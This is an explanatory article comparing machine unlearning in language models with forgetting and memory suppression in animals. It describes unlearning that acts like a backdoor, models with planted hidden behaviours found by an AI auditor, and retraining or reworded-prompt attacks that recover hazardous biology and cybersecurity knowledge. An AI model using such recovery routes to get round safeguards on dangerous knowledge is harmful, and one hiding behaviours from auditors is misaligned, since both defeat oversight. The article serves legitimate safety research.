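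With the penalty, the model's internal preference stayed near 50%, as expected if the fact is gone. The Llama model answered 84.7% of the retained questions, compared with 81.0% for gradient difference alone and 89.2% before unlearning. The penalty also made the forgotten facts harder to recover by further training, though NPO, an older method without the penalty, came close on this model. The results are encouraging, but they come from small models, and the penalty targets only one way of hiding knowledge. Training could still leave a fact in place but stop the rest of the network from using it.

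### Hidden knowledge in 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had released as supposedly having unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The study covered 23 models and used a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report.

In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D. Some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

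A correct answer may also rank first simply because it is the most plausible of the four sentences. Testing versions of these models that had never seen the hazardous material would show how often this happens, but nobody has trained any. Still, plausibility alone seems unlikely to explain why correct answers ranked first a majority of the time, when guessing would put them first a quarter of the time. Experiments on the internals of several of the models also suggested that they had kept the knowledge. The other nine models may have lost more of it, but a low rank doesn't prove erasure either.

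The study found two main ways of hiding knowledge:

- Some methods work like a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input triggers. Text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that disrupts the model's internal calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test belong to this group.
- Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, block the answer near the output. The model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers, and later layers then push it down. These methods greatly increase the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, much as in the example with Paris.

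The backdoor resembles the amnesic shadow, since a cue triggers a broad disruption that could also affect harmless work on the same subject. The block near the output is more like balancing inhibition, because an opposing signal cancels an answer the network has already produced. These resemblances don't mean that the networks work like brains, since training only had to lower a score and both mechanisms lowered it. According to 凤凰网, the models were not deliberately pretending to be ignorant.

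Changing the neurons that support a fact can make a model give a different answer, whereas the order of the answers mostly stayed the same in the 14 unlearned models. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap changed the neurons that help a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer who fits the remaining clues. For 15 of 18 facts, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the answer.

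The same neuron readings can reveal other things that a model doesn't say. Shone and Dunlap gave an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, a set of models with small add-ons that changed their behaviour. Fifty-eight of the add-ons had hidden behaviours, such as making a model give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The auditor identified 40% of the hidden behaviours from outputs alone. It identified 61% when it could also push the model along the main directions in which training had changed it, and 75% when it had the neuron readings as well. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, and another copy of Claude graded the results. The comparison still gives a good reason to inspect a model's neurons as well as its answers.

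### When blocking recall is enough

Whether suppression is enough depends on its purpose and on who has access to the system. Someone troubled by a bad memory may only need it to intrude less often. Nardo and Anderson mention that people who were better at suppressing words had fewer distressing memories in the week after watching a traumatic film. Those people didn't need to forget the film, and many might not have wanted to.

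For an AI model, blocking can be enough if a company runs the model on its own computers, keeps the weights private and controls any further training. Users can then interact with the model only through prompts. The block must still work against rewording, other languages and indirect questions, and the company can add filters and monitoring in case it fails. Incorrect or outdated facts are an easier case, because a leftover trace of the old answer may do little harm if the model reliably gives the new one.

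Blocking access to knowledge is sometimes better than erasing it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that knowledge of virology can help one person create a vaccine and another design a deadly pathogen. It aims to limit access to such knowledge while letting trusted users keep it. Erasing the knowledge from the only copy of a model would take it away from those users too.

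Inhibiting recall isn't enough if people can download the weights or train the model further, because they may be able to weaken or bypass the inhibition. It is also a poor response to a request to delete personal data, because a model that refuses to reveal someone's address may still store it.

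## Choosing where knowledge is stored during training

A developer could decide before training where a model will store certain knowledge and later delete that part of the network, instead of searching the trained model for the knowledge to remove. Neuroscientists can similarly choose in advance which cells in a mouse's brain will hold a memory, as well as tag cells that were active during learning.

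### Memory allocation in the brain

Memory allocation determines which neurons in a circuit become part of an engram, the group of neurons that stores a particular memory. Many neurons receive the relevant signals, but they appear to compete to join the engram, and those that fire easily at the time of learning are more likely to be included. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* describes evidence from the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells fire when an animal is at a particular location. Neurons that were more excitable just before an animal explored a new place were more likely to become place cells. Experimenters could also create a place cell by exciting a silent neuron whenever the animal was at a certain spot.

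Han's team chose its amygdala cells by giving them extra CREB. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* reports that this lowers the threshold at which the cells fire. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* reports that in one experiment, when mice heard a tone they had learned to fear, neurons with extra CREB were three times as likely as their neighbours to switch on the activity gene *Arc*.

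Cho, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event*, used light to choose which cells would store a fear memory. They gave some neurons in the lateral amygdala two proteins, one that makes a neuron fire under blue light and another that silences it under yellow light. Thirteen mice received 30 seconds of blue light immediately before fear training, and ten did not. All the mice then heard a 30-second tone that ended with a foot shock. The next day the researchers played the tone for two minutes, with yellow light during the first minute only.

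Silencing the cells with light reduced freezing in the 13 mice whose cells had been excited before training (p < 0.001). Silencing a similar but random group of cells in the other ten mice had no effect. The mice's fear of the training box also remained intact. Exciting cells for half a minute before training had therefore influenced which cells the memory of the tone depended on.

When Cho and colleagues repeated the training 24 hours later, silencing the chosen cells no longer reduced freezing. Exciting the same cells again just before the second session did not keep the memory in them. But the memory did stay in the original cells when the second session came only six hours after the first.

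Synaptic plasticity, as well as excitability, influences which cells store a memory. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, researchers used light to prime certain synapses so that learning would strengthen them, and the memory tended to form in the manipulated cells. Weakening the synapses soon after training abolished this effect.

### Masking the gradient

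Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, choose where a network stores knowledge by controlling which parts of it each example can change. The developer labels some of the training data and sets aside part of the network for it, such as a group of MLP neurons. Training then works as follows:

1. The network processes an example in the usual way, with all its neurons taking part.
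2. The algorithm computes the loss and sends the gradient backwards through the network.
3. At each neuron covered by the mask, it multiplies the gradient by a number that depends on the example's label. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it.
4. It updates the weights using whatever gradient reaches them.
5. After training, the developer deletes the neurons set aside for the labelled data. A little more training on other data can repair some of the damage.

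Suppose a network has two neurons, A for virology and B for everything else. Each has one incoming and one outgoing weight, all four equal to 1, and there is no nonlinear function. A virology example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 3. Each neuron adds 1 to the output, so the network outputs 2. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary training step raises all four weights to 1.1.

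Gradient routing applies the mask (1, 0) to the activations of A and B. The mask stops the gradient at B's activation, before it reaches B's incoming weight. The gradient still reaches B's outgoing weight, which lies between the activation and the output. A later version, selective gradient masking, blocks changes to both of B's weights.

| Training step | A's weights (in, out) | B's weights (in, out) | Output | Output after deleting A |
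|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 2.42 | 1.21 |
| Gradient routing | 1.1, 1.1 | 1, 1.1 | 2.31 | 1.1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 1.1, 1.1 | 1, 1 | 2.21 | 1 |

Only the last method leaves B exactly as it was, so deleting A also deletes everything learned from the example.

Cloud and colleagues trace their idea to modular machine learning, which trains parts of a network for different tasks. The later methods in this section draw on the same tradition. Cloud and colleagues don't cite memory allocation as their inspiration, and the resemblance is loose, because exciting a neuron gives it an advantage over its competitors, whereas a mask of 0 prevents some weights from learning at all.

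### Digits, forests and viruses

Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Their network represented each handwritten digit as 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone, to see what that half contained. The decoder's average error per pixel was about 0.08 to 0.09 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0.31 to 0.33 for 0 to 4, which it reconstructed as almost the same blur every time.

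This separation also required a strong penalty on large values in the code. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only half of the digits can also reconstruct the other half, presumably because they share many strokes. The mask controls which examples change a part of the network, but what that part learns can still be useful for other examples.

The next experiment used a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove the model's knowledge of the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The comparisons included data filtering, which leaves the unwanted stories out of training, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal state on those stories.

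When every forest story had a label, filtering held up best against retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU after the researchers allowed for its general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, before and after retraining. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as more data was routed.

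In a model with 700 million weights, the team routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general educational text, so the initial damage was not selective. The researchers then trained the model on general text for 32 steps, followed by two biology papers for up to 20 steps. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement hardly changed the result, so the damage extended beyond those words. Training on two papers is a very weak attempt at relearning, though, and most of the initial rise in the biology loss had already disappeared.

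### Absorption

A developer who can label all the virology data has little need for gradient routing, since filtering out that data would keep the model from learning the material. In practice, labels are incomplete. A model trained on filtered data learns from every virology document the filter misses, but a model trained with gradient routing may store much of that material in the neurons set aside for virology, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

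They suggest that labelled examples teach the chosen neurons features that also help with related, unlabelled examples. On those examples, the chosen neurons already supply part of the answer, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. In the two-neuron example, suppose A has learned to add 2 to the output instead of 1. An unlabelled virology example now produces the correct output of 3, so the error is zero and B doesn't change, even without a mask.

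Absorption therefore requires the chosen neurons to be active on unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which gives each kind of data its own module and runs only one module at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the general module, which learned about forests from them. Removing the forest module did not remove the knowledge if any labels were missing.

The effect can also extend further than a developer intends. In another model, the team routed the word "California" to a single number in the network's internal state. The same number became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the mask did not include them. This helps if the labels miss some of the dangerous material, but it could also pull harmless related knowledge into the part that the developer will delete.

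### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed the version that masks weights directly. It treats three kinds of data differently:

- For data labelled for removal, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the chosen weights change.
- For data labelled as safe, the algorithm sets the chosen weights to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
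- For unlabelled data, training is normal, which leaves room for absorption.

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so some biology remained in articles about other subjects. For the same general ability, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering out the biology articles, or than a stricter filter that also took out medicine, chemistry and the environment. It reduced general ability by about as much as training with 5% less computation would.

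The team tested how well the method tolerates missing labels by training a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then removing the part meant to hold Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights. The test was fairly easy because the unlabelled stories closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and the chosen weights may absorb those less well.

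To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until they matched an ordinary model on biology. The model that had unlearned biology through RMU took 50 steps. The one trained with selective gradient masking took 350, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 325 steps for the model filtered only for biology. The masked model was also somewhat weaker in general, which may have slowed its relearning. Its recovery curve was nearly the same in the later part as that of a filtered model with equal general ability. Masking therefore appears to have resisted relearning about as well as filtering, and far better than RMU.

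### Memorisation sinks

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) identifies two drawbacks of masking. The general neurons learn nothing from the masked data, even though it may contain useful grammar and vocabulary. They also adapt to the presence of the neurons set aside, so deleting those neurons can harm predictions on unrelated text. Selective gradient masking reduces the second problem by doing some of the training without the chosen weights.

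Ghosal and colleagues change which neurons are active rather than modifying the gradient. Each document trains a shared group of neurons and a small set of "sink" neurons determined by the document's identification number, while the other sinks are off. When the shared neurons learn a detail found in only one document, training on other documents keeps overwriting it. The sinks are overwritten less because fewer documents use them, so they tend to learn these details first and leave little for the shared neurons to memorise.

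Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text and repeated children's stories. A model that has memorised a story predicts it much better than a new story, and turning off the sinks closed at least half of this gap. With the sinks off, the models still did about as well or better on new text than models that had seen each story only once. In smaller experiments, the method still worked when up to 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but it became much less effective at 50%. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could extract the stories, and much of the memorisation may remain in the shared neurons.

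### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled gradient routing up to models with 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small modules to each MLP for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised body of code. A text labelled as virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. The developer can then run the same model with any combination of modules switched on.

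The team measured what remains by how much training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. General knowledge of English accounts for part of such a score, because it helps to predict any text. With half of the labels missing, removed subjects scored 0.60 in an 800-million-weight model, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

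With complete labels, the modules and low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights trained on each subject after the main model) both matched filtering on the removed and retained subjects, with little loss of general ability. The advantage of routing is therefore clearest when labels are incomplete or when a developer wants several modules active at once, a setting in which the adapters interfered with one another.

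The modular models stayed close to filtered ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Retraining on about half a million tokens restored roughly as much in the modular models as in the filtered ones. That is little retraining, since Shilov's much smaller model needed 92 million biology tokens to recover fully. Roland's team also did not test whether the separation survives instruction training, which nearly all commercial models go through. In Cho's mice, a second round of training made the chosen cells unnecessary.

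### Moving knowledge after training

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to avoid training a new model from scratch. Their method, REX, works on models whose MLPs are divided into experts. It copies the experts that are used much more for hazardous text than for general text, then trains the copies on hazardous text while training the original experts on general text without the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

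One of the three models tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has about 35 billion weights. The table gives its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, and on a broad test of general knowledge. "Fine-tuning" here means further training on ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
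|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copied experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Copied experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Copied experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the copied experts in place, then deletion | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 32.4% to 42.8%, which is much smaller than the rebound after RMU alone. But this result applies only if the developer does the fine-tuning and deletes the copied experts afterwards. If someone downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it directly, the score rises to 63.0%.

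That is almost the same as the score before the RMU clean-up, and one of the other two models shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning without life-science material seems to have undone the clean-up, which suggests that the remaining weights had held much of the knowledge all along. Moving the knowledge still helped, because the score stayed about 16 points lower than with RMU alone. The general-knowledge score was 5.2 points lower than the original model's, with most of the loss in biology and health. The team did not test the method with mislabelled data.

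Nobody knows where ordinary training stores a given piece of knowledge, so it is difficult to judge whether a method has found all the relevant weights. *LACUNA* (2026) uses masks to plant personal data in known weights, so researchers can check whether an unlearning method changes the right ones. It divides the data into six groups, three to forget and three to keep, and each group can change only its own weights. A method that passes this test could still fail on an ordinary model, where knowledge may be less neatly contained.

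### Knowing in advance what to remove

Most of these methods require the developer to know what to remove before training begins. Storing virology in a removable module doesn't help if chemistry later turns out to be the greater danger. The methods are even less suited to privacy requests, because nobody can predict who will ask a company to delete their data. Developers who divide knowledge by subject also have to decide early whether facts useful for both vaccines and weapons belong in the removable part.

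In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) avoid part of this problem by preparing to remove any document. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, using each article's title to select 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. At run time, the developer can leave any article's sinks inactive. Facts found only in that article then mostly became inaccessible, while facts that also appeared in other articles survived, much as in a model retrained without the article. The model performed as well as an ordinary one on general language tests. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the method withstood a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

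Leaving an article's sinks inactive doesn't change any weights. This suppresses the information rather than erasing it, because anyone with the weights, the code and the article's title could select the same sinks again. The developer can erase the information by setting the sinks' weights to zero, but other articles use them too. On average, about 75,000 articles share each sink, and one deletion removes 1.25% of every other article's sinks. After 80 deletions, a typical remaining article has lost about 63% of its sinks. Permanent removal is therefore practical for a few articles, but not when requests keep arriving.

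The developer must also still choose the unit of removal, in this case an article, before training. Removing individual articles suits a publisher who wants a particular text withdrawn, but it works much less well for hazardous knowledge, because the properties of a dangerous virus may appear in hundreds of articles, and the shared neurons learn whatever many articles have in common.

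## Testing whether knowledge is erased or only inaccessible

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the answer, or it may still store it but fail to retrieve it. Psychologists faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. They taught the material again and timed how long it took, and researchers now test unlearned models in much the same way.

### Savings in relearning

Ebbinghaus timed how long he needed to learn a list of syllables well enough to recite it, waited, and then timed himself relearning it. His measure, called savings, is

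savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn a week later, the savings are 40%. Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve plots these savings, which were about a third after a day and about a fifth after a month. Someone can show savings on a list without recalling any of it, so the measure can detect memories that a recall test misses.

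Fast relearning is weak evidence that a memory survived unless it is compared with how fast the person learns an equally difficult list they have never seen, because practice makes people better at learning any list. Similarly, a network might relearn a "forgotten" subject quickly just because it knows related ones.

### Silent engrams and ordinary forgetting in mice

In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues labelled dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice learned to fear a place. They then injected a drug that blocks protein synthesis, which a memory needs to last. The next day the mice froze much less in that place than untreated mice, but they froze when light activated the labelled cells. These cells had not gained the usual synaptic strength, but they still had preferential connections to engram cells in the next region. In *Forgotten memory storage and retrieval in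 Drosophila* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues mention a similar recovery in mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease.

*Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary forgetting is reversible, not only forgetting caused by drugs or disease. Mice like to explore new things, so a mouse that remembers an object spends less time on it than on an unfamiliar one. A day after training, the mice clearly preferred the new object, but two weeks later they explored both equally.

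The number of labelled dentate gyrus cells was about the same at both times, but fewer of them became active again in the later test. O'Leary and colleagues then tried to bring the memory back in two ways:

- Eight mice received three minutes of light on the labelled cells just before the two-week test, and they preferred the new object. Eleven mice that received no light did not.
- Five mice spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test, and they also preferred the new object. Eleven mice without this reminder did not.

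The reminder works like a savings test, because five minutes with the objects was too short to form the memory from scratch. Mice given only those five minutes showed no preference an hour later. The evidence from light is weaker, since the difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.04).

O'Leary and colleagues found that the forgotten engram's cells had fewer and smaller spines after two weeks, so their conclusion that the engram was still intact goes too far. Enough of it remained for the mice to recognise the object with help.

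### How long a forgotten memory lasts in flies

Wang and colleagues came closer to finding when a memory really disappears. They trained fruit flies once to associate an odour with a 90-volt shock, and the flies stopped avoiding the odour within a day. The researchers later gave them a milder, 30-volt session, which taught untrained flies little or nothing. The flies that had forgotten began to avoid the odour again if this session came 2, 6 or 8 days after the original training.

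Several controls suggest that this was an old memory and not a new one. Neither the odour nor the shock alone brought it back, and it did not return when the researchers swapped the two odours in the mild session. The memory still came back when they reduced a dopamine receptor in neurons that need it to form new associations. Recordings showed that, eight days after training and without any reminder, certain mushroom body neurons responded more strongly to the odour the flies had learned to avoid.

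After 20 days, the mild session no longer worked. This comparison used only six groups of flies on each side, and a stronger reminder might have succeeded. But Wang and colleagues estimate that the change in the neurons also lasts about 20 days, which makes real loss more likely than the behaviour alone would suggest. The memory probably did not last for ever, but it outlasted the flies' ability to recall it by at least a week.

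### Why relearning one thing can restore another

In neural networks, relearning some items can also bring back others. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described this effect in 1986, using a small network that linked written words to meanings. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* repeats the study with modern software. Its network learns 20 random associations and then loses half its weights. Retraining it on 18 of the associations partly restores the other two.

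In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 pairs of random patterns until it had learned them all. They then trained it on five new pairs without rehearsing the original ones, which damaged its memory of the original pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The effect also appeared when they retrained it on only ten.

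Because the pairs were random, the retrained ones contained no information about the rest, so the other pairs that the network recovered must have survived in its weights. Each weight helps to store many pairs, so retraining on a few pushes all the weights towards their old values.

A single unit with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is the sum of each input times its weight, with no nonlinear function. Suppose it has learned the right output for two inputs, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and random damage then shifts its weights by v₁ and v₂. The errors are

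first item: v₁  second item: 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂

Gradient descent on the first item changes only the first weight, because the second input is zero. It therefore removes v₁ and leaves an error of 0.8v₂ on the second item. If each weight shifts by 0.5 in a random direction, there are four equally likely cases:

| Shift in the weights | Squared error on second item | After relearning the first item |
|---|---|---|
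| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Relearning the first item lowers the expected squared error on the second by 36%, which is the square of the overlap between the two inputs. With the same overlap, blocking the France cue in the small matrix weakened Brussels by 36%. Relearning helps the second item only on average. In two of the four cases the second item gets worse, because the two shifts had almost cancelled out and relearning removes one of them. If the damage is equally likely to point in any direction, the second item gets worse about 39% of the time.

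The small effects add up with more items. Hinton and Plaut calculated that, for random inputs made of zeros and ones, retraining a simple network on 50 of 100 items would at first improve each of the other 50 by 94% as much as each retrained item. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues, and there is none for two items whose inputs don't overlap.

The effect of relearning also depends on how the weights were damaged. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) developed the theory for weights that drift at random. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) proved that if the weights shrink towards zero instead, relearning some items increases the error on the others, on average. In the two-weight unit, suppose the first item's correct output is 1 and the second's is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Halving both weights gives an average squared error of 0.25 on the second item, and relearning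 the first item raises it to 0.34.

Relearning tests can mislead when an unlearning method shrinks weights, as selective synaptic dampening does. If the weights were halved, doubling them would recover the answers to both items, but relearning one item would, on average, make the other look more thoroughly forgotten.

The evidence in people is mixed. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which people learned a scrambled keyboard and partly forgot it. Relearning some of the letter positions improved their memory of the rest. Other studies found no such benefit, and showing people part of a list they have learned often makes the remaining items harder to recall.

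### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this kind of transfer to test language models. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which the year was 1949 and a model learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the weights should end up the same in both worlds, apart from chance differences in training. In symbols,

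I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information. A value of zero means that the unlearned weights reveal nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate how much of the unlearned information remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so correct answers on the test should come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning, not from the retraining.

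Transfer can happen here for two reasons. Retraining may push shared weights back towards their old values, as in the two-weight unit. It may also weaken an inhibitor that cancels many answers at once, so that answers outside the retraining set also return.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, with three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Their measure is

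recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, much of the knowledge it was meant to remove came back.

The recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers to 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. A model that only guessed would score 25%, for a rate of 42%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model's recovery rate would be 80%. This adjustment makes the results a little weaker but doesn't change the conclusion.

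The results were different for facts added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then applied the same methods. The recovery rate remained high after RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so 35% is close to no recovery. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that use invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning methods, including AI Engram, look better than they are.

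The test can also detect deliberately hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those years by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining the model on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were blocked separately, retraining on some facts might leave the others blocked. The test also requires independent facts, so it is hard to apply to skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

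*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model can infer a removed fact from related knowledge, even knowledge it holds with low confidence. For example, a model that has lost someone's birthplace might still work it out from where their parents lived. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that a test should give the model as little new information as possible, because otherwise the test may teach the model the fact it is meant to detect.

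### Microsoft's study of recovery through prompts

Prompts can recover knowledge without any change to the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues measured how often this happens. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, published on 30 November 2026, also describes the study. The researchers used TOFU and a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, and applied four methods that change the weights (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO). In the main test, the models had to forget two invented authors, covered by 40 questions.

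Several of the methods worked when judged by forget quality, which compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model that never saw the two authors. They scored above 0.91, where 1 is the best possible score.

The team then used another language model to vary the prompts, for example by rewording questions or placing them in a different setting. A judge model rated how much of the right answer each response revealed.

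| Model and questions | Responses that revealed the answer |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning, varied prompts | 87.5% |
| After unlearning, varied prompts | 72.8–84.3%, depending on the method |
| After unlearning, plain questions in seven other languages | 2.95% |

The way TOFU measures forget quality helps explain the contrast. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, so a high value means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models. With 40 questions, the test could easily miss a difference. It also used ordinary questions, the kind that unlearning most directly trains a model to fail.

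The recovery figures have weaknesses too. A response counted as a leak if the judge scored it above 0.2, a low threshold. The researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. Some of the prompts were multiple-choice questions or unfinished passages, which can contain part of the answer. The most useful comparison would therefore be with a model that never learned about the two authors, given the same prompts and judge. The higher that model scored, the more of the recovered answers would come from the prompts rather than from memory.

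The low figure for other languages also doesn't show whether the knowledge is erased or only inaccessible. The models learned about the authors in English and may never have been able to answer well in Hindi or Arabic.

The overall conclusion still seems right, partly because other kinds of evidence support it. Deeb and Roger found hidden knowledge through retraining, and Shone and Dunlap found signs of such knowledge in most of the unlearned models they examined.

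### RepSelect: editing where relearning doesn't reach

The two-weight unit suggests how to make unlearning last longer. Relearning the first item repairs the first weight but leaves the second unchanged, so an unlearning method meant to remove the second answer permanently should change the second weight.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) apply this idea to language models. They first looked at the main directions in a model's activations on hazardous biology text. The strongest directions mostly represented common words and broad subjects such as viruses, which also appear in harmless text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest accounted for 36.4% of the variation in activations on harmless text. Weaker directions were more specific to the hazardous material.

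Sondej and colleagues then measured what share of each weight change, across all the directions they analysed, fell within those 50. The share was 34% for relearning and 33 to 41% for four existing unlearning methods. Those methods changed the same directions that relearning would later repair, and damaged harmless knowledge in the process.

RepSelect weakens the strongest directions before each update. For an activation a, the change is

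a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a · vᵢ)vᵢ

where the vᵢ are the strongest directions (512 by default), λᵢ is the strength of each, and λ_min is the strength of the weakest one in the group. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its contribution, and the weakest keeps all of it. The method treats the output side of each weight matrix in the same way. Only about 6% of the resulting weight change falls in the top 50 directions.

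The researchers compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five datasets. Two of the datasets covered flattering users and helping with cruelty to animals, which are unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge. The researchers stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. They then retrained each model on related material that excluded the test items, and measured the probability it gave to each word or word fragment of the unwanted answers.

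After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in this probability was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's in every combination. These ratios partly reflect how little the other methods did within the strict limit on damage. On biology, NPO and RMU barely changed Llama's answers even before retraining. The probabilities themselves are more informative:

| Model and subject | After RepSelect | After retraining | After retraining by someone who knows the method |
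|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal cruelty | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, animal cruelty | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

The biology results are impressive because very little of the knowledge came back. The animal-cruelty results are much weaker. Sondej and colleagues report a 13% reduction on that dataset and argue that reductions of this size compound across tokens, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability. That calculation applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful content in many other ways, so the chance of a harmful answer need not fall nearly as much.

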